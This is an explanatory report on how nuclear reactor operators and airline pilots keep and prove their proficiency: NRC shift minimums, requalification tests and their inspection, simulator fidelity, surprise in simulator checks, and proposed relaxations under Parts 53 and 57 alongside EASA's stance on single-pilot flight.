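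In 1987 the NRC explained what counted as a shift. Some companies put more operators on duty than the rules required. The agency welcomed this as good for safety, but with too many operators on duty, each might do too little to stay proficient. NRC staff therefore said that operators who take credit for a shift must "engage meaningfully and fully" in the duties of a required position. A company could count extra operators if it rotated the duties among them, but normally no more than one extra operator for each required position.

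This guidance is not binding, but it goes further than the airline landing rule, which leaves open whether a pilot has to fly any of the landing by hand. It is meant to exclude operators who sit in the control room just to collect hours, though a quiet shift at steady power still counts.

An operator who misses the minimum must complete 40 hours of shift work under the direction of an active colleague, in the position the operator will return to. The 40 hours must include a complete tour of the plant and all shift handover procedures. A representative of the company then certifies that the operator has completed the hours and that the operator's qualifications are current.

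Reactivation therefore takes fewer hours than staying active for one quarter, and it requires no test, whereas a lapsed airline pilot has to fly for a check pilot, with a simulated engine failure on one takeoff. Inactive operators still have to keep up with requalification training and examinations, so the nuclear rule is less lenient than this comparison suggests. But an operator needs the same 40 hours after one quarter away from the controls as after six, although nothing in the research on skill decay suggests that the two absences weaken skills equally.

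### The list of 27 tasks

Section 55.59 requires each plant to run a requalification program of at most 24 months and to start the next promptly after each one ends. In its standard form, the program includes lectures, practice at the controls, and evaluation. The practice covers 27 control manipulations and plant events, as far as they apply to the plant's design. Operators must do the first 12 every year and the other 15 every two years. The table gives examples.

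| Type of practice | Every year | Every two years |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the reactor's condition | Startup; shutdown; manual control of the water supply to the steam generators; power changes of 10 percent or more with manual control of the rods | |
| Losing equipment or supplies | Leaks of reactor coolant; loss of electrical power; loss of feedwater | Loss of condenser vacuum; turbine trip; break in a main steam line |
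| Failures of controls and instruments | | Malfunction of an automatic control system that affects the chain reaction; loss of a channel of the protection system; failure of a nuclear instrument; control rods that are out of position or will not move |

Bainbridge recommended much of this list for people who supervise automation. Operators practice doing by hand some tasks that an automatic system often does, and they practice responding when an automatic system goes wrong. The airline rules have a similar but shorter list in the extended envelope training, which pilots repeat every two years.

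The intervals are harder to justify. All the failures of automatic controls and instruments are in the two-year group, while startups and shutdowns, which operators also get to do on the real plant, are in the annual group. An operator facing a false instrument reading has to work out which display to believe. The pilots in Casner's study were bad at this and rarely had a chance to practice it on ordinary flights. But some annual events, such as a coolant leak, also take a good deal of diagnosis, so operators practice the general skill more often than every two years.

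The rule lets operators use a simulator for any task they do not do at the plant, which is the only sensible way to practice for a major leak. Senior operators, who are licensed to direct other operators as well as work the controls, get credit for tasks they direct. A senior operator could therefore complete the whole list without touching a control, which is reasonable practice for supervising but weak evidence that they could fill in for an absent operator.

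### Programs that replace the list

A company can also ask the NRC to approve a program built on a "systems approach to training." The company analyzes the operator's job, sets learning objectives from that analysis, designs training to meet them, tests whether trainees have mastered them, and revises the training based on how people perform at work. An approved program replaces the standard requirements for lectures, practice and evaluation, including the list of 27. The written examination and the annual operating test are still required.

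This resembles the Advanced Qualification Program at US airlines and has much the same advantages and drawbacks. The simulator must still be able to reproduce every item on the list that applies to the plant.

A company could most easily neglect the last step, revising the training. Under the NRC's inspection procedure *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2025), inspectors choose significant mistakes that operators made in the real plant and check whether the company changed its training as a result. They also review one or more cases in which the company decided that no extra training was necessary.

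### What the tests involve

The operating test has an individual part and a crew part. In the individual part, each operator performs at least five short tasks, normally with one evaluator watching. Two are in the simulator or control room, two are in the plant, and the fifth can be of any kind. At least two of the five must be "alternate path" tasks, in which the usual steps do not work and the operator has to use another method. The NRC considers a one-step task too easy and one with more than 30 steps probably too hard.

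In the other part, a crew responds to at least two simulator scenarios. Each should include a major disturbance, at least two critical tasks (the actions that matter most to safety), and five or more malfunctions, at least one of them after the crew has started its emergency procedures. Evaluators judge the crew's communication, the supervisor's directions, and what people do at the panels. This tests much more of the job than a count of shifts does, and it is closer to what went wrong at Three Mile Island, where the first problem hid a second.

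Operators take the written examination once in each program, usually near the end. The NRC expects it to have at least 30 questions. Operators may use reference documents, so a question counts as flawed if they can answer it just by looking something up.

The annual operating test must take place once every calendar year, so a company could hold one test in January and the next in December of the following year, almost 23 months later. But companies typically test operators near the middle and the end of each two-year program.

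Crews at the same plant take the test in different weeks, so someone could pass the questions on to a later crew. The company writes several versions of the test, and fewer than half of the tasks or scenario events in a later week may repeat earlier ones. It also has to keep people who have finished a task away from those who have not. These precautions make it harder for operators to predict which faults they will face, but they still know the week of the test.

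### Two years in the life of one license

Elena Marsh, a hypothetical operator, works 12-hour shifts at a plant whose two-year requalification program begins in January. In the first quarter she works 18 shifts in the control room and spends several days in the simulator. In April her manager temporarily assigns her to help plan a refueling shutdown. By June 30 she has worked only four of the five shifts she needed in the second quarter.

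On July 1 Marsh still has her license, but she may not run the controls. She has kept up with her training, so she only needs reactivation. Three 12-hour shifts would total 36 hours, which is too few, so she works four under an active operator. She tours the plant and takes part in the shift handovers, and a company representative signs the certification. The reactor runs at full power the whole time. By the middle of July she is back at the controls, and in December she passes her operating test.

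In November of her second year, she takes the written examination and another operating test. She passes the written part. In one simulator scenario, an automatic control system begins to pull the control rods out of the core, which raises the power. Marsh sees the rods moving but waits for her supervisor to notice, and she switches to manual control too late to pass. The company takes her off shift and gives her extra training.

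Her new test has to be as demanding as the part she failed, so she responds to at least two more scenarios. The company has to change each event from the old scenarios enough that the correct response is different, so that she can't pass by memorizing what she should have done in November. (In some cases, when one person fails in a crew scenario, a company may retest that person on one or more individual tasks, which is a narrower test.) Marsh passes in December and returns to her crew. The next two-year program starts in January.

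Marsh was licensed for all 24 months, but for two short periods she was not allowed to work on her own. In July, four steady shifts were enough to put her back at the controls, though she may already have had the weakness found in the November test.

A reactor operator's license lasts six years. To renew it, the operator needs evidence of completing the requalification programs and working competently, an estimate of the hours spent at the controls, and a medical certificate. The license covers only the plant named on it and expires if the operator leaves the company. A pilot's qualification on a Boeing 737, by contrast, is useful at any airline that flies one.

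### Who checks the examiners

The company writes, gives and grades the requalification tests. For a first license, the company may write the examination, but NRC examiners review and administer it, according to the NRC's *Operator Licensing Program Feedback* (2025). Until 1994, every operator had to pass a requalification examination conducted by the NRC during the six-year license. The NRC can still give the requalification tests itself, but it normally accepts the company's certification.

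Testing its own operators gives a company a conflict of interest. If it fails an operator, it has to take that person off shift, pay for more training and find someone to cover. If it fails many, it attracts the regulator's attention. The people who design the test also work alongside the people who take it. But they know the plant far better than a visiting examiner would, which probably makes their scenarios more realistic.

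The NRC deals with the conflict by inspecting the tests. Under the version of its procedure that took effect in January 2025, inspectors watched operators at work in the control room four times a year and in training or examinations another four times. Every two years, at least two inspectors also carried out a longer review while operators were being tested, normally spending a week at the plant. They reviewed a complete written examination, ten or more individual tasks and at least four scenarios. If more than 20 percent of the questions were flawed, they reviewed a second examination. They also watched the evaluators to see whether they noticed the operators' mistakes and judged their performance correctly.

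The inspectors also compared one complete crew's attendance, test results and shift records with the conditions of each license. They examined at least one reactivation, if there had been any. They also examined at least one failure to confirm that the operator had retrained and passed a new test. The NRC budgeted 96 hours for the review held every two years and about 34 hours a year for everything else, which averages 82 hours a year for a typical site.

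Each year the inspectors also calculated two failure rates, one for individuals and one for crews. A rate above 20 percent counted as a performance deficiency, meaning the company had fallen short of what the NRC expected, usually without breaking a rule. At 50 percent, the NRC would consider a broader inspection of the plant's training, under a procedure that the NRC (2026) updated in January for the first time since 1995. If the NRC no longer trusted a company to run its own examinations, it could conduct them itself.

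At a plant that tests 60 operators, up to 12 could fail without exceeding the 20 percent threshold. Each failure changes the crew rate more because there are fewer crews. With six crews, one failure gives a rate of 17 percent and two give 33 percent. The individual rate includes anyone who failed any part of the examination, even if that person retrained and passed a week later. It therefore measures how many people had a weakness on the day of the test, and everyone who failed may be fully qualified again by the time an inspector reads the number.

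The threshold doesn't show how many operators usually fail, which could be 2 percent or 15 percent. Even an actual pass rate would be hard to interpret, because a rate of 98 percent could mean that the training is excellent or that the test is easy. Only someone who has read the test and watched people take it can tell which. A company also has less reason to write a hard test if a high failure rate brings inspectors. The reviews of test quality are meant to catch tests that are too easy, and they are more informative than the pass rate.

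Inspectors recorded how many operators at the site held licenses and how many took the examination, and asked the company to explain any difference. Without this step, a company could raise its pass rate by delaying tests for its weakest operators. Anyone using pass rates to estimate how many people can do a job would need the same two numbers.

The NRC has since reduced this oversight. Its commissioners voted on March 25, 2026, to scale back inspections. Together with changes made in 2025 and proposed changes to security inspections, this cuts standard inspection hours by 38 percent, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Morgan Lewis, a law firm with a nuclear practice, reports in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) that the narrowed inspections include the review of requalification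 done every two years. The NRC (2026) reissued the procedure on May 1.

The agency argues that American plants have performed better since the current oversight program began in 2000, so inspectors can concentrate on larger risks. That may be right about the plants as a whole, but requalification depends on companies grading their own staff, and outside inspection is the main reason to trust the grades. The vote did not change the requirements for operators, but if the tests slowly became easier, pass rates would stay the same or rise, and it might take years for anyone to notice.

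### The minimum crew

The rules also set how many licensed people a plant must have on duty. The NRC introduced these minimums in July 1983 in response to the Three Mile Island accident, and they took effect the following January, according to its *Task HF1*. Under section 50.54(m) of Title 10, a site with one operating reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on every shift. If the reactor is shut down and cold, one of each is enough. Otherwise, a senior operator must be in the control room at all times, and a second licensed person must be at the controls. Part 53, a newer set of rules, provides for "generally licensed" reactor operators at some plants (eCFR).

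The NRC takes even short breaches of its control room staffing minimum seriously. Its *Control Room Staffing Below Minimum Regulatory Requirements* (1995) describes a supervisor who left the control room for about 40 seconds to watch an operator carry out part of a test, realized the mistake and went back. At the Byron plant in Illinois, the control room was staffed below the minimum for about 22 minutes in October 1993, with one reactor shut down and the other at full power.

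Because the crew size is fixed, we can calculate how many operators a plant needs. Four people on duty around the clock work a total of 35,040 hours a year. If each operator can work 1,800 hours on shift, the plant needs about 20, plus more to cover training weeks and illness. The minimum for active status is low by comparison. Four positions with two 12-hour shifts a day provide 728 individual shifts in a 91-day quarter. At five shifts each, that is enough to keep about 145 operators active, roughly seven times as many as the plant needs. No company would spread the work so thinly, but a plant could meet the shift rule with operators who had far less practice than its regular crews.

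### How Britain does it

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation licenses the site but, unlike its American counterpart, does not license individual operators. Under standard condition 12 of the site license, the company must ensure that only "suitably qualified and experienced persons" do work that affects safety, and must appoint "duly authorised persons" to control and supervise operations where necessary. The regulator does not examine each authorised person, but it can require the company to stop using any it considers unfit.

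The American and British systems differ less in practice than they appear to, since American companies also train their own operators and grade their requalification tests. But to keep active status, an American operator must work a minimum number of shifts, which is the same at every power plant, and an inspector can check the operator's shifts against the roster. Condition 12 sets no such number, so a British company has more freedom to match its requirements to the job, for example by asking for more practice after a longer absence. The regulator then has to judge whether the company's arrangements are good enough.

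## What can a simulator test show?

Passing a simulator test shows that a pilot or a reactor crew handled a few failures correctly, in a close copy of the real machine, on a day when they expected something to fail. Regulators have put a lot of work into making simulators accurate. It is harder to keep crews from expecting a failure, and experiments with airline pilots suggest that this expectation makes a considerable difference to their performance.

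### Copying one control room

American reactor operators normally take their tests in a plant-referenced simulator, which reproduces the control room of one particular plant. The consoles are the same, the crew uses the plant's own written procedures, and a computer calculates how the reactor would respond to each action. Section 55.46 of the NRC's rules, reproduced in eCFR's *Simulation facilities*, requires the simulator to be good enough to run the whole operating test and whichever of 27 listed tasks apply to the plant. This rules out unfamiliar controls as the reason an operator failed, and the NRC says it lets examiners "make pass-fail judgments with confidence."

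Some operators train on a simulator that does not exactly match their reactor. NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Simulation Facilities for Use in Operator Training, License Examinations* (2022), a staff draft, gives an old count of 72 simulators for 104 reactors, so some simulators had to serve more than one reactor. Reactors at the same site are often nearly identical, but they can differ in details.

The technical requirements come from an industry standard, ANSI/ANS-3.5, which dates from 1979. It covers what a control room simulator must reproduce and how it must perform, but sets no criteria for using the simulator in a training program, according to ANSI's *Nuclear Power Plant Simulators for Use in Operator Training and Examination* (2018). The NRC's guidance lags behind the standard. The latest version listed in NRC's *Power Reactors (Division 1)* is from 2011 and endorses the 2009 edition.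 NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2026), issued for comment in April, would endorse the 2018 edition.

A company has to keep testing its simulator as long as it uses it. The NRC defines this performance testing as a comparison of the simulator's performance with the "actual or predicted" performance of the plant. For a routine power change, engineers can compare the simulator with recordings from the real reactor. No plant has recordings of most serious accidents, so for those they have to compare the simulator with calculations. If the calculations and the simulator share a mistaken assumption about how the reactor behaves, the test will not reveal it.

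Engineers used to test the model of each system separately, normally once, before the simulator went into service. Since 1998 the standard has favored running the scenarios that crews will face and checking that the simulator behaves correctly throughout. The 2009 edition added sections on testing the model of the reactor core and on testing the simulator after real events. Scenario-based testing concentrates effort where the company will use the simulator, but engineers then look least closely at events nobody plans to train for.

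When testing reveals a discrepancy, the company must correct it, though section 55.46 sets no deadline. The company must keep test results for four years, or until newer ones replace them. Before an operating test or an inspection of the requalification program, it must also show the NRC any failures it hasn't corrected. Until 2001, companies also sent the NRC reports every four years. The agency explained in the Federal Register that it dropped these reports because it had found them "of minimal value."

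### Replacing practice on the real reactor

Before 1987 the NRC did not assume that simulator experience was as good as experience at a plant. Few plants had their own simulator, and the technology was uncertain. The rules the NRC adopted that year required license applicants to make five significant changes by hand to the real reactor's power or chain reaction.

Companies found it awkward to have license applicants operate the controls of a real reactor, because they prefer to run reactors steadily. *Rulemaking Plan for Changes to 10 CFR Part 55* (Travers, 1999) describes plants that were restarting after a long shutdown and had to interrupt the increase in power so that applicants could take turns at the controls. In a simulator, an applicant could try a wider range of changes, with more time for individual instruction.

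The NRC's 2001 rule lets applicants make all five changes in a plant-referenced simulator, on two conditions. A reactor responds differently with different fuel, so the simulator must reproduce the plant's most recent core load, meaning the fuel now in the reactor or, during refueling, the fuel that was there just before. The exercise must also run as planned, without anyone making allowances for the simulator's faults or departing from the procedure.

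These conditions address a problem that Travers had raised. A simulator could meet the industry standard and still combine past and current features of the plant with modifications the company was planning. Instructors can warn trainees about known differences, but an applicant who has never changed the power of the real reactor can't compare the simulator with that experience. Applicants still need on-the-job training, so they know the plant somewhat, but they can now get a license without having made any of the five changes on a real reactor.

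The licensing rules may soon change again. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the NRC has proposed a broad overhaul that would add flexibility in licensing control room staff. Its summary does not mention simulators.

### Why airline simulators needed better stalls

The FAA rates full flight simulators under Part 60 of its regulations. A simulator copies a type of aircraft, and higher levels require more realistic motion, visuals and handling. To qualify a simulator, its operator compares its responses with data from flight tests, such as how quickly the nose rises after a given movement of the controls. The operator repeats these tests in stages each year, and the FAA normally does its own evaluation annually.

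A simulator's high rating used to be little evidence that it reproduced full stalls accurately, because flight-test data mostly covered normal flying and the approach to a stall. Beyond that point, the simulator largely extrapolated from data that no longer applied. A real aircraft might drop a wing or shake violently while the simulated one sank gently with its wings level. A pilot could then learn a recovery that worked only in the simulator, and pass a test on it.

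The FAA therefore amended Part 60 in 2016, before full-stall training became compulsory in March 2019 as part of extended envelope training. Simulators used for this training, including existing ones, had to meet new standards. Their aerodynamic models have to remain usable to at least 10 degrees beyond the wing's stall angle. Test pilots rarely take large airliners deep into a stall, so data for this range is scarce. The FAA accepts models based partly on wind-tunnel work and engineering judgment, and a pilot who knows how the aircraft stalls has to assess the result.

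Ten degrees is enough to practice a prompt recovery, which is what airlines want pilots to learn. It would not cover the later part of the Air France 447 accident, when the wing was meeting the air at more than 35 degrees. An examiner could not use such a simulator to test whether a crew would recover from that state, because nobody has established that the simulated aircraft would respond like a real one there.

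### Two simulators that taught the wrong lesson

American Airlines 587, an Airbus A300, crashed in New York on November 12, 2001, killing 265 people. Shortly after takeoff it flew through the turbulent wake of another airliner. The first officer pushed the rudder pedals hard back and forth several times, and the forces broke off the tail fin. The NTSB blamed these unnecessary rudder movements and named the sensitive design of the rudder controls and the airline's training in recovering from upsets as contributing factors.

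Part of that training was a simulator exercise in which wake turbulence rolled the aircraft steeply. The simulator temporarily held back the effect of the pilots' controls so that they would experience a large roll. A real A300 in ordinary wake turbulence would roll much less and respond immediately. The NTSB concluded that the exercise could give pilots an exaggerated idea of what a wake does to a large airliner and encourage them to use too much rudder. A captain who had once questioned the first officer's heavy use of the rudder pedals recalled him answering that the airline's training called for it. He may have had other reasons for the habit, but the exercise rewarded it. The simulated fin could not break off, so pilots could not learn from the simulator that the technique was dangerous.

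The clearest nuclear case is Three Mile Island, whose operators had trained on a simulator belonging to Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer. During the accident, they were misled by the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling system. The level rose while the pressure fell, which can happen when the top of the tank leaks. The President's Commission found that the simulator could not produce that combination of readings, so no amount of training or testing on it could have revealed that the operators would misinterpret them.

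American operators' current plant-referenced simulators are far better, and section 55.46 requires them to cover leaks of reactor coolant. But the rule requires a simulator to respond correctly only to conditions that it "has been designed to respond" to, so somebody still has to think of the condition first. More recently, simulator designers left out the stiffness of the 737 MAX's trim wheel.

### When people know what is coming

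Even a check in a perfect simulator would have a flaw, because pilots know roughly which failures they will see. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, measured how much this matters. They gave 18 airline pilots three events that pilots regularly practice: a stall, wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) near the ground, and an engine failure on takeoff. Each pilot faced each event twice, once in the form used in training and once in less predictable circumstances, as might happen on a real flight.

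The pilots responded appropriately and much alike when the events came in the familiar form, but their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly when the same kinds of event came unexpectedly. The researchers concluded that pilots had practiced responding to these events much more than recognizing them. In an ordinary check, a pilot knows from the schedule that the next exercise is a stall and only has to carry out the recovery.

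The experiment tested only eighteen pilots, and the unexpected events may also have been harder for other reasons, because the circumstances changed along with the pilots' expectations. But the pilots knew they were in a simulator study. A pilot on the fourth flight of an ordinary week has less reason to be alert, so the experiment may have underestimated the effect.

Landman and colleagues found a similar pattern in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017). Twenty airline pilots recovered from a stall in a simulator, once when they expected it and once when they didn't. They had more trouble following the recovery steps when the stall surprised them. The same pilots faced both stalls, so a difference in basic ability can't explain the result. An examiner who had seen only the expected stall would have overestimated how well they could recover from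 an unexpected one.

Varied, unpredictable practice can reduce the gap. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Landman and colleagues split 20 pilots into two groups to practice handling an aircraft that had become difficult to control. One group practiced in a predictable order with little variation, and the other practiced with more varied and less predictable problems. When the researchers then surprised both groups with a new problem, the second group applied what they had learned better. The study was small and tested the pilots soon after training, so it does not show whether the advantage would last until the next annual check.

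### Changing the questions and keeping them secret

Nuclear companies vary their tests and keep crews apart. Section 55.49 of the NRC's rules also forbids operators and companies to compromise a test, intentionally or not, and section 55.46 extends this duty to the simulator. Leaks could still help an operator, because some material may be repeated. If fewer than half of an operator's five individual tasks may come from earlier weeks, an operator who had heard everything about those weeks' tests could recognize two of the five.

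An airline check under the ordinary American rules is easier to predict because the list of maneuvers is public. Pilots know that an engine will fail around takeoff, though perhaps not which one. Airlines with their own approved programs have more freedom to build realistic flights from interchangeable events, so two crews face different combinations.

These precautions prevent people from memorizing answers and force them to diagnose the problem, which brings the test much closer to what went wrong in Casner's experiment. But people still know that a failure is coming, even if they don't know which one. A reactor crew that responds to five malfunctions in an hour and a half gets one about every 18 minutes. On an ordinary shift, the first odd reading is more likely to be a faulty instrument than the start of an accident. The crew therefore has good reason to be more suspicious in the simulator,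 and an examiner can't tell how suspicious they would be at the plant.

In principle, an examiner could make crews less likely to expect a failure by running sessions in which nothing goes wrong. If only one four-hour session in ten contained a serious failure, crews would have much less reason to expect one. But the company would then need an average of 40 simulator hours to watch one crew handle one failure, or 240 hours for six crews. Letting a routine exercise run for an unpredictable time before anything goes wrong would take less simulator time, but would remove only some of the expectation.

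### How far a pass reaches

The shortest nuclear operating test has only four critical tasks. If examiners picked the four at random, a crew that could do 80 percent of all possible critical tasks correctly would have a 41 percent chance (0.8⁴) of getting all four right, and a crew that could do 95 percent would have an 81 percent chance. One clean test therefore cannot distinguish well between a good crew and a mediocre one. Several years of tests can do so better, provided the scenarios differ and the crew's skill has not changed much.

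Examiners also have to decide how serious each mistake is. The NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) reports that the agency has aligned the grading of mistakes in the operating test more closely with their importance for safety. This makes a pass stronger evidence that a person can avoid dangerous errors, but weaker evidence that the person works precisely. The detailed scores would be more useful than the pass-or-fail result for telling whether an operator has become slower or clumsier.

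A pilot's check or a crew's set of scenarios also lasts only a few hours. That is long enough for most aviation emergencies, because the aircraft will be on the ground by then, but reactor emergencies can continue for days. After the tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan on March 11, 2011, several reactors lost power and cooling at the same time, and operators had to work for days with few functioning instruments. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) found that the plant's guidelines did not cover this combination of events and that the operators had not been properly trained for it. A perfect performance in a two-hour scenario would not have shown that a crew could keep making good decisions on the third day, with exhausted colleagues and three damaged reactors.

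## When do regulators stop requiring a human who can take over?

The NRC requires less of reactor operators when a company can show that its plant would stay within a radiation limit after an accident even if nobody touched the controls. These operators still need training and tests, but they get their licenses automatically with the job, and the company proposes how to retest them. European regulators have not accepted a similar argument for leaving one pilot alone at the controls of an airliner, because nobody has shown that this is as safe as having two pilots there.

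### Two kinds of operator under Part 53

Part 53, an optional set of rules for new plants, became final on March 30, 2026, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). It covers many kinds of reactor, including large and complex ones, and sorts them by whether people have to act in an accident. Operators at an "interaction-dependent-mitigation" facility must act to keep the consequences within limits, while the design of a "self-reliant-mitigation" facility does this without them. For example, the chain reaction might slow down by itself as the fuel heats up, and the remaining heat might escape through the walls without pumps or electricity. The company has to support its claim that the design is enough with a safety analysis that does not rely on human action.

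Self-reliant plants can use generally licensed operators. A general license covers a whole class of people, so individuals don't apply for it and the NRC doesn't issue them a document. An early draft of Part 53 described "certified operators" whom the NRC would not license at all. The final rule still requires some kind of license, as the Atomic Energy Act does for anyone who manipulates a reactor's controls.

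Under eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs*, the company must still use a systems approach to train these operators, and the NRC must approve the program before the company uses it. Trainees have to work the controls of the plant or a suitable simulator. Anyone who fails a requalification examination must stop work until they have retrained and passed another one.

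The NRC is much more involved with individually licensed operators than with generally licensed ones. Under eCFR's *Training, examination, and proficiency program*, it approves each initial examination in advance, either gives it or lets the company do so, and decides whether to license each applicant. For generally licensed operators, the NRC approves the company's examination program and may watch the examinations, but the company decides who has passed. The company can also excuse someone from an examination if its approved program allows this, while only the NRC can excuse an applicant for an individual license.

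Individually licensed operators must take a complete requalification examination at least every 24 months. For operators without individual licenses, the company proposes "an appropriate periodicity," which could be longer than 24 months if the NRC agrees.

For both groups, the company writes a proficiency program that sets out how operators stay in practice and what they must do after a lapse. These operators do not have to work a fixed number of shifts every quarter, as those at existing plants do. The NRC approves the program for individually licensed operators along with the plant's license, but the section on generally licensed operators does not include an approval step.

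Part 53 therefore drops the shift count even for plants whose safety depends on operators. Operators must still stay proficient, and a company could set a stricter standard than the old one. But each approved program defines "as needed to maintain proficiency" for itself, so inspectors, as in Britain, will have no common number to check against a roster, and operators at different plants will be harder to compare.

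### Microreactors with nobody on site

NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) proposes a new Part 57, which would take the same idea further for very small reactors. These produce between a few kilowatts and several tens of megawatts, and a company might build one in a factory and ship it to a military base or a remote town. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* lists six design attributes that would help determine which reactors qualify, including how well a reactor controls power, removes heat and holds in radioactive material.

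Part 57 would call a plant "operator-independent" if its design demonstrates that no operator action is needed to keep radiation doses within a set limit. If any action is needed, the plant would be "operator-dependent" and the NRC would license its operators individually. Operator-independent plants could use generally licensed operators, who would not need the medical examination required for individual licenses. The company would report their names to the NRC once a year.

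The table compares the three sets of requirements.

| | Part 53, individually licensed | Part 53, generally licensed | Proposed Part 57, generally licensed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training program | NRC approves it | NRC approves it | NRC inspects it but does not approve it |
| First examination | NRC approves each examination and decides on each license | Company decides who passes, under an approved program | Company decides who passes, under an approved program |
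| Requalification examination | At least every 24 months | At an interval the company proposes | Company proposes the methods and the standard for passing |
| Staying in practice | Company's program, which the NRC approves | Company's program | Company's program |

Part 57 would set no fixed minimum crew. A company would propose a staffing plan and support it with an analysis of what people at the plant have to do. Once the NRC approved the plan, the company would need a license amendment to change it. For training and tests, the company could use a simulator that reproduces only part of the plant, or the plant itself, instead of a full copy of the control room, if it showed that this met the requirements.

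The proposal also allows for remote operators. Its rules on drug testing and fatigue would cover people who run or maintain a reactor from a remote control station. At sites with no staff, the company would have to check its stock of more highly enriched fuel at least every six months.

A reactor could also raise or lower its own power in response to an outside signal, such as a change in electricity demand, which is called "load following." Current rules do not permit this, but Part 57 would allow it if automatic controls, automatic protection, or a qualified person who is watching and can step in immediately would keep the reactor safe. A company could therefore rely on the automatic systems without assigning anyone to watch each change.

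Someone would still be responsible for the plant. Only licensed people could operate the controls, except during supervised training or practice, and they would need displays that let them judge the plant's condition and a way to shut the reactor down at once. But the NRC expects that at some plants "very long periods may elapse" before anyone has to control the chain reaction by hand. An operator there could keep the license for years without doing so, as long as the job might one day require it. The company's proficiency program would have to make up for the lack of practice, but the proposal sets no minimum number of exercises.

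### Executive Order 14300 and the September proposal

Part 57 is one result of Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on May 23, 2025. The order directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and to create a process for licensing microreactors in large numbers. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 had already required the agency to develop ways to license them. Congress required Part 53 in an earlier law, the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, so the order cannot be the original reason for Part 53's two classes of operator.

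The NRC followed with a broader proposal in September 2026, "Regulatory Enhancements for Reactor Licensing, Decommissioning, and Operational Oversight." It had said in February that this rulemaking would revise Part 55, which contains the current rules for operators' licenses. HPS (2026), a society of radiation safety specialists, also lists Part 55 among the parts affected. The NRC's summary, which gHale reproduces, describes the change for operators in one line: "Add flexibility for licensing reactor control-room staff."

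Parts 53 and 57 are for new plants, but the September proposal would also apply to existing ones. The existing plants' safety analyses still rely on operators, and a new licensing rule does not change how the reactors behave. "Flexibility" could mean a different examination format that might test the same skills just as well. If it meant less practice, the NRC would need evidence that operators stay proficient with less practice, and there is very little.

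Neither proposal had become final by late October 2026. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (Hale, 2026) reported on October 28 that the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order was a different rule, about reusing safety data from government reactor projects. The order set a November 23 deadline for the final microreactor rule (Part 57), but the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's September 1 schedule gave January 26, 2027, for that rule and March 31, 2027, for the September proposal. Public comments on the September proposal closed on November 9, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Plants Get Minor Paperwork Tweaks*. The shift minimum and the tests in Part 55 still apply at existing plants until a final rule changes them.

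### Why airliners still have two pilots at the controls

EASA commissioned a study of two ways to fly airliners with fewer pilots at the controls. In the first, two pilots board a long flight, but one flies alone during the cruise while the other rests. In the second, only one pilot is on board. The study, published in 2025, concluded that with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that even the first is as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

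A pilot alone at the controls might fall asleep or become ill, and has no colleague to catch mistakes. Toilet breaks are also a problem. The resting pilot can come back, but may need several minutes to wake up fully and understand the situation. The captain of Air France 447 returned from his rest less than three minutes before the crash. But two copilots were at the controls of that aircraft, so having a second pilot there does not guarantee safety either.

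The study found that the case for equal safety was incomplete, but it did not establish that flying alone in cruise is dangerous. EASA puts the burden of proof on those who want to remove the second pilot, and the NRC likewise makes a company demonstrate that its reactor needs no operator action. This is easier for some reactors because they can shut down and cool off without help, while an aircraft has to keep flying until it lands. Embraer's automatic takeoff system doesn't change this, since both pilots remain at the controls.

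EASA's work on AI so far also assumes that a person stays involved. The agency distinguishes between AI that assists a human, AI that works in a team with one, and advanced automation that acts largely by itself. An AI assistant might suggest an airport for an emergency landing and leave the decision to the pilot, while advanced automation might divert the aircraft itself. EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning covered only the first two categories. In November 2025 the agency proposed its first standards for trustworthy AI in aviation and took comments on them into 2026. An AI system that met standards for assisting pilots would not necessarily give an airline grounds to remove a pilot.

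### The arguments over relaxing the rules

The economic case is strongest for very small reactors. Suppose a plant employs 20 operators, about enough to staff the current minimum crew, and each costs $200,000 a year. If the plant runs all year, they add about 46 cents to the cost of each megawatt-hour from a 1,000-megawatt reactor and about $91 at a 5-megawatt reactor. A remote town might then keep burning diesel because of a staffing rule written for a plant 200 times as large. The NRC estimates that Part 57 would save the industry and the agency between $3.76 billion and $11.84 billion, depending on the discount rate, but that includes savings from faster licensing and other changes as well as staffing.

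Relying less on people may also improve safety, because people can make an accident worse, as the operators at Three Mile Island did when they cut back the emergency cooling. A reactor that stays safe without operator action is better protected against a confused crew than one that needs the right action within ten minutes. NRC Chairman Ho Nieh argues that the September proposal keeps strong safety margins while removing unnecessary constraints. Acharya (2026), in *NRC proposed rule aims for speedier microreactor licensing*, quotes him as saying that Part 57 "is designed to deploy microreactors with safety, scale, and speed."

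The main weakness of the case for relaxing the rules is that the safety analysis might be wrong. An analysis can show that a reactor needs no human help in any accident its designers thought of, but operators may matter most in one the designers missed. Under the relaxed rules, operators facing such an accident might have very little practice, which is the problem Bainbridge described.

The NRC acknowledges some of this in Part 57. It writes that it "cannot predict every possible scenario," so it would let generally licensed operators depart from the plant's license conditions in an emergency if public safety required it. At existing plants, that authority belongs to senior operators. Deciding when to depart from those conditions takes a good understanding of the plant, which is hard to keep up without practice. An operator who has watched a reactor run itself for five years may be badly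 prepared to make that decision.

The NRC also warns that small, isolated crews can fall into groupthink, in which people hesitate to speak up against unsafe practices. Coworkers in these crews may be less reliable at noticing that a colleague is unfit for duty. The agency suggests that people outside the crew could help by observing its members over video.

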